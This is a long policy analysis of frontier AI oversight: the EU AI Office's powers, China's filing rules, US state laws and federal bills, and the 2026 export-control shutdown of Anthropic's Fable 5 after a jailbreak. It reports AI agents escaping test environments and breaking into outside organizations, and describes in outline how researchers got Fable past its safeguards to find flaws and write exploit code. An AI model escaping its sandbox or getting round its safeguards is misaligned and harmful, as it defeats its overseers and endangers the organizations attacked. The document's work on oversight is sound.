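The case for using an intelligence agency is that it has knowledge and facilities civilian testers lack. The NSA's analysts may know which products a hostile state is trying to break into and can check whether a model finds the same weaknesses. They can also test the model on copies of military networks that no outside company could see.

But the NSA also wants these models for its own work. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the NSA was already experimenting with a version of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This work gives the agency a reason to want a model to be good at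 hacking, and perhaps a reason to keep quiet about some of the flaws it finds. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, argues that AI governance should be in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Himes' position, that both the intelligence agencies and Commerce should take part, seems more practical, because civilian testers can't replace the NSA's knowledge.

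The order selects models only by their cyber capability, so a model that could give excellent help with a biological weapon would not qualify if it were poor at hacking. The August framework reportedly refers to national security risks in general, which might include such a model, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests themselves as cybersecurity assessments. The government still depends on CAISI for the other dangers.

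Models that a company uses only internally are another gap, because the 30-day window is tied to a planned release. A developer may ask about a model in development, but has little reason to if it plans no launch. Nolan notes that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing that involved an unreleased model. A review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

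The right length for the review window is less clear. The Congressional Research Service warns that a review may be too short to identify potential risks. But during each extra week of review, trusted partners such as banks and software maintainers can't use the model to find flaws in their own systems, and other developers may be close to releasing something just as capable. A fixed minimum of two or three weeks, extended only when testers find something serious, would address both problems better than a maximum of 30 days does.

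The Congressional Research Service says coverage could have gaps if major companies decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. It also notes that companies that take part may face more probing questions from officials about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own red-teaming. The order relies on existing appropriations to fund the work. The service suggests that Congress consider whether to keep the approach voluntary or require testing of certain models before release.

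## Laws and bills that compel evaluation, audit or reporting

Other governments acted before Congress decided. The European Union can demand access to a model and test it, and China requires companies to pass a content test before they open a chatbot to the public. Three American states have also passed laws on frontier models, but these require only disclosure and private audits. The laws differ in whom they cover, what officials may demand, who does the testing and how they penalize refusal.

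### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 covers every company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must red-team and otherwise test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

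The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, which would normally start by requesting documents. The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) allows the Commission to request the technical documents that developers already have to keep, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If officials suspected that a company had skipped its tests for hacking ability, they could ask for the test reports. They may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a formal request.

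According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The second ground does not require a failed request for documents, so the office could go straight to testing a model that concerned it. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

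Article 92 mentions access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that officials may ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. They can have every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that the developer cannot learn the test questions. Confidentiality rules bind the testers.

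AI Office staff or independent experts appointed by the Commission do the testing. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This may considerably reduce the number of available experts, because many people who can test frontier models learned by working with the companies that build them. However, past contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, and the Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

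If the Commission finds a serious problem, Article 93 of the AI Act lets it require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial review suggests a breach of the Act. Developers don't need a licence to release a model, so the Commission can stop a launch only if it learns of the danger in time.

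Article 101 sets the fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, and a company with turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Refusing access is also punishable, so a developer can't avoid a fine by keeping testers away from a model it expects to fail. The Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

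#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect a few days earlier, did not change this schedule. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, noted that the delay would not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. The Commission's updated text of Article 92 shows no amendments.

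Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers before the office, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office also sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* treats those questions as a separate exercise. The number of companies that had to answer security questions is not public.

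OpenAI and Anthropic were among those questioned. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The office sent them after the two companies' AI agents had broken into outside organizations and after it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still reported questions to the two companies. The office has apparently not yet tested a model under its powers, ordered a withdrawal or imposed a fine.

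The Commission has threatened to go further. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a company's internal tests (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that it doesn't apply. However, the Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that arise from a model's development, and the Commission could rely on that requirement.

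It is also unclear whether the Commission can test models before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says it can. Article 92 does not rule this out, but a developer could argue that the Act does not yet apply to an unreleased model. The Commission has a much stronger case once customers in Europe can use the model.

Staffing is another limit. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A team of 36 can read documents from the leading developers but would probably need the outside experts to test several models in depth at once.

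### China's filing system

China's rules apply to AI services rather than to the models behind them. The main ones are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any generative AI service that is offered to the public in mainland China and could shape public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this includes general chatbots. A company that develops a model without offering it to the mainland public is exempt, however powerful the model is.

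The company carries out the assessment itself or hires another firm to do it. A technical document that a national standards committee published in February 2024 sets the tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of another set, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, so that a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything. The company must also have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data.

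The company then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submits its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials also test the model themselves. The Financial Times' *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) reported that officials put batches of questions, many of them about political topics and President Xi Jinping, to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee at one company said that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process took months. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had accepted filings for 346 services.

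This "filing" process resembles licensing, because a company cannot lawfully open a covered service before completing it. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules, and companies must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask.

Unlike the European Union and the United States, China requires a test before launch, but the test is mainly about content. The 31 risks include subversion, ethnic hatred, discrimination and violations of privacy. The technical document mentions malware and biological weapons as longer-term concerns but sets no test for a model's ability to help with them, so a model could pass every question and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

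### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, though the law did not cover the 2026 breaches by AI agents. They must also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

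New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law with such a requirement.

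Under all three laws, the model stays with the company. State officials in California and New York read what the developer publishes or reports, and in Illinois a private auditor will check the developer's work. These laws can still change companies' behavior. California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, for example by skipping a promised test of whether its model can help with biological weapons. But a state that relies on disclosure will learn of a dangerous ability only if the company, or someone it hired, looks for it and finds it.

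### The Defense Production Act precedent

The federal government has required AI developers to report on their models once before. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed the requirement under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defense. The order covered companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

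These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and their red-teaming results. They did the testing themselves, and the order did not require them to hand over a model. Willfully ignoring a demand for information under the Defense Production Act is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but executives would presumably take the prison term seriously.

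In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never completed it. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. No court had ruled on whether a law written for wartime production could support a standing duty to report on commercial software. Presidents can thus quickly impose such reporting requirements, or end a predecessor's, without Congress.

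### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. Under the bill, private organizations would do most of the inspection.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The spending test covers companies that invest heavily in models before they earn much from them. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem if developers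 learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

All covered developers would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model and, in some cases, a model deceiving its developer. Large developers would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An outside auditor would check each year whether they had followed it.

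A company could pass that audit by promising very little. The bill therefore requires very large developers to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, and would report to the company and the department at least every six months. It would also cover models the company uses only internally, which the review under Executive Order 14409 largely misses. Officials could order extra assessments and read the full reports, but the bill does not require developers to give them the model.

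Verifiers would judge safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Almost any commercially successful model could meet this standard unless verifiers give extra weight to rare disasters. For example, if a verifier thinks a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss is $100 million, and a popular model could easily produce more value than that in a month.

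The bill partly addresses auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and a developer may not make an auditor's fee depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the verifier. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Few firms might enter the business without some protection, but such broad immunity leaves the possible loss of a license as the main penalty for careless work.

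#### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order with evidence. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. The company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other violations of the bill would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

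The section would also bar any federal official, including the president, from using any other authority to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have given OpenAI a basis to challenge the request to hold back GPT-5.6. But officials could avoid the restriction by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign users.

In return for federal oversight, states would lose the power to set their own risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting requirements for AI developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ones this is meant to override. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue developers under the federal law.

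LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the broader Great American AI Act, which circulated as a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that these developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report accidents to CAISI and undergo audits by verifiers that CAISI licenses. The draft would also write CAISI into law. The FRONTIER Act instead gives the licensing and reporting work to a new under secretary of Commerce, so CAISI would gain less from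 it than from the draft.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers above a computing threshold would have to take part before they could offer a model on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to supply the model's code, weights and training data on request, and those that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

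The Energy Department is a reasonable choice because its national laboratories have classified facilities and experts on nuclear weapons. The bill's main difficulty is that it requires participation but does not say how quickly officials must finish, so a slow program could delay a release almost as effectively as refusing a license. The senators introduced the bill in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January unless it passes before then.

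Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a newer bill on 24 September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

### Who wants mandatory testing

Outside testing now has support from both parties and from AI companies. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House after several AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into real organizations. They asked for CAISSI (the renamed CAISI) to lead work on safety standards, and for CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to become federal testing sites. Universities and qualified private companies would also test models (Johnson, 2026, *Senators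 press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

Their best argument is that companies choose their own testers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face because OpenAI invited it to. Its president, Chris Painter, told Congress in September that OpenAI tightly controls who gets access to its unreleased models. Testers may publish some findings, such as those about catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements stop them from discussing others. Even an honest and skilled tester has a reason not to upset a company that could decline to invite it back.

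The heads of the three leading American developers also back outside testing before release, but they want different institutions to oversee it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their proposals to existing regulators:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from the start.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, which American brokerage firms fund and a federal agency oversees. Its reviews would begin as voluntary and could later become a condition of selling a model.
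- Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an international forum led by the United States and modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify companies and countries, and those that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

Only Amodei's proposal would give an American agency the power to block releases immediately. Hassabis's would be voluntary for developers at first, and Altman's would need agreement among governments.

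The companies have something to gain from mandatory testing. A developer that delays a launch for testing loses customers to a rival that does not, and a mandate would make both wait. All three executives also want national rules in place of different ones in each state, and a federal law that did this would save their companies from complying with several sets.

### The case against mandates

The strongest objection to a mandate is that it would give more power to a government that has underfunded CAISI and has not always used its power carefully. An official who can block a model for safety reasons could also block one because its developer had offended the president, and a company waiting to launch would have little time to go to court. Under a voluntary system, the developer can refuse.

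A mandate could also fail if the agency lacks the capacity to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI evaluations before release. CAISI could not block a model under this proposal, and the developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier release. An understaffed agency would let models through untested while the public assumed somebody had checked them. Removing the deadline would solve that problem but leave developers waiting indefinitely.

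Key terms in these laws can also be hard to define. The institute compares the difficulty of defining "critical safety incident" to the problems with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials had still not settled what counted as a reportable incident under that law. Frontier models change substantially in that time. Computing thresholds are easier to apply, but they measure the computing power used to train a model instead of what it can do, and a law that takes years to amend may end up covering the wrong models.

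Opponents also worry that compliance would be much harder for startups and open-source developers than for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have the lawyers and security staff to handle certification. Critics quoted by Axios fear that the largest companies would help write rules that protect them from competition. The Trump administration has resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" because it thinks this would slow American companies in their race with China. Some conservatives object that the federal bills would override state AI laws. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called doing so a "non-starter".

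These objections apply more strongly to a power to block releases than to a duty to hand over a model for a fixed period, which would limit both the delay and what officials could do with a bad result. High revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most startups. The duty would achieve little unless the government hired enough testers, but the voluntary agreements depend on the same staff. Political misuse is harder to prevent, and the FRONTIER Act's hearings, written findings and court review are the most developed safeguards against it in any of the bills.

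### The laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Who is covered | What the state may demand | Who tests | Cost of refusal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documents, access to the model and its weights, risk reduction, withdrawal | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
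| China's Interim Measures | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Security assessment, filing, explanations of training data and algorithms | The company or a firm it hires, then regulators | No lawful launch; suspension of the service | In force since August 2023 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Published framework and model reports, incident reports | The company | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
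| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Published framework, incident reports | The company | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Private auditors | Not compared here | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Training plans, security measures, red-teaming results | The company | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
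| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Frameworks, incident reports, audits, emergency suspension | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | In House committees |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The model, its code, weights and training data | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | In Senate committee |

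## Export controls used to withdraw a released model

In June 2026, American officials decided that an unsafe AI model was already in public use, but Congress had passed no law on recalling one. The officials turned to export controls, which require a company to get a government license before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide within five hours of receiving their order.

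### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. When its filters detect a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, they pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Government testers had attacked these safeguards before the launch. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic says that the government approved the release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports only that officials did not object.

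Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The government may have played a larger part than this account suggests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

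Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The administration and Anthropic also disagreed about who could use Mythos. The administration had approved 111 organizations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. The jailbreak may therefore have given officials an opportunity to impose export controls they were already considering.

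On 12 June, officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the models. He argued that the bypass was too narrow to justify a withdrawal. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a national security threat. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. Both accounts could be true, because a company that had launched its product three days earlier might not regard hours of argument on one afternoon as a warning.

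Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei realized that the order effectively meant taking the models offline, and he phoned Lutnick that night. Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

### How a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as physical goods. Under these rules, an export can take place inside the United States. If an American company gives controlled source code to a French engineer in its California office, the law can treat this as an export to France, which lawyers call a "deemed export". American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

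The bureau normally changes its rules in public, but it can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that imposes a license requirement immediately. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. In the one he sent Anthropic, Lutnick ordered the company to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model or transferring it to a foreign national inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed the executive order that disclaims mandatory licensing.

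Americans could in principle have kept using Fable, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A billing address shows where customers live, not their nationality, so a service limited to the United States would still have reached foreign students and workers there. Business customers made the problem harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a company's internal tools may automatically send requests to a model on behalf of foreign employees or contractors. Anthropic would have had to trust these customers to check their own users. It suspended access for everyone because the order was already in effect and the penalty for a mistake was prosecution.

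### How access returned

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by the end of that weekend, but talks stalled on 16 June. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes insufficient and asked for more.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the license requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable, which had stayed offline, became available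 to the public again on 1 July.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it interrupts ordinary users' harmless coding work more often.

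Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards, it is unclear why the model had to go offline. The US official's account, in which CAISI kept asking for fixes, seems to conflict with Anthropic's. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, and CAISI has not published an assessment that would settle it.

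### Was the order lawful?

The EU's AI Act explicitly empowers the Commission to order a model's withdrawal, but Congress did not write US export law with unsafe AI models in mind. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Lawfare), Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal framework plausible but thinks the legal answer depends on what exactly the government was controlling.

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the company's servers, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, some of whom might be the people best able to fix the jailbreak.

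The government could instead treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some cyberattack software. Working attack code might therefore qualify, but a recipe or a translated letter would not. To ban all foreign use on this theory, officials would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers.

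The weakest theory is that using the model is itself an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* develops the objection. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Fable users see the model's answers, never its weights or source code. The government's best reply is that a rival could distill the model by collecting a huge number of its answers and training its own model on them. But the same regulations exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even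 though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answers a release.

The order was also much broader than its stated reason. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and he cited a regulation on that danger. But his ban applied to all foreign nationals, and would have covered a nurse in Manchester and a Canadian programmer in Seattle. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this breadth unprecedented and says it is unclear why Anthropic alone received such an order. It urges the Commerce Department to explain the threat publicly and state what a developer must do to remove it.

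Four House members, two from each party, asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 export control law requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary.

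No court resolved these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A future administration could send the same kind of letter, and the company that received it would be just as unsure whether to obey or sue.

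### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's capability level. On this view, only Fable's filters kept the public from using an exceptionally capable hacking tool, so even a small flaw in them was alarming. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a group linked to China of having used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

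One official gave Axios a different reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. A better filter would not have solved that problem. It is still unclear whether officials wanted a repair or just more time.

Anthropic argued that Amazon had found nothing special. It ran the same tasks on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also gave cybersecurity expert Katie Moussouris a copy of outside research on bypassing the safeguards, and she reached a similar conclusion. The researchers had given Fable code with known flaws. Fable refused at first, and they needed several manual steps to get scripts that tested whether a repair worked. Moussouris argued in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s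 Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that defenders do this every day. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. They wrote that models of this class were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

The comparison with other models shows that what Fable produced was harmless enough, but it does not rule out that someone could have extended the technique to reach the model's full abilities. Anthropic responds that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior, and had not found one. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, but the government has published no technical evidence, so the critics have the better case on what is publicly known.

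In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order implied, arguing that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. This follows if every model has such weaknesses, as many security researchers believe. Officials could reply that their standard applied only to models as capable as Mythos. That would exempt today's weaker models, but each developer's next model may be capable enough to fall under the standard.

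Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would need some way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a serious one, and the industry had none. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

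- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools offer
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could discover it

Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A scale like this would at least make both sides argue about the same thing, though it would not bind the government.

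### The second intervention: GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, officials intervened again, this time before a launch, asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. OpenAI started with about 20, according to Quartz (2026), and the government approved access "customer by customer". The Decoder reported that Lutnick phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against going ahead without approval from more agencies, even though OpenAI had already shared the plan with senior officials.

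CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after working with officials and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But OpenAI had earlier complained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer networks.

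OpenAI's restriction lasted 13 days and came as a request, with no license or threat of prosecution, and nobody lost a product they were already using. Anthropic received a legal order with criminal penalties, and its customers lost a model in the middle of their work. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals in the UK had been piloting the model.

Timing explains part of the difference. Officials could ask OpenAI to wait because GPT-5.6 was not yet out and the two sides were already discussing its release. OpenAI also knew what had happened to Fable when it agreed to wait. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the new model had "Mythos-like" capability, which would be a consistent reason for acting in both cases.

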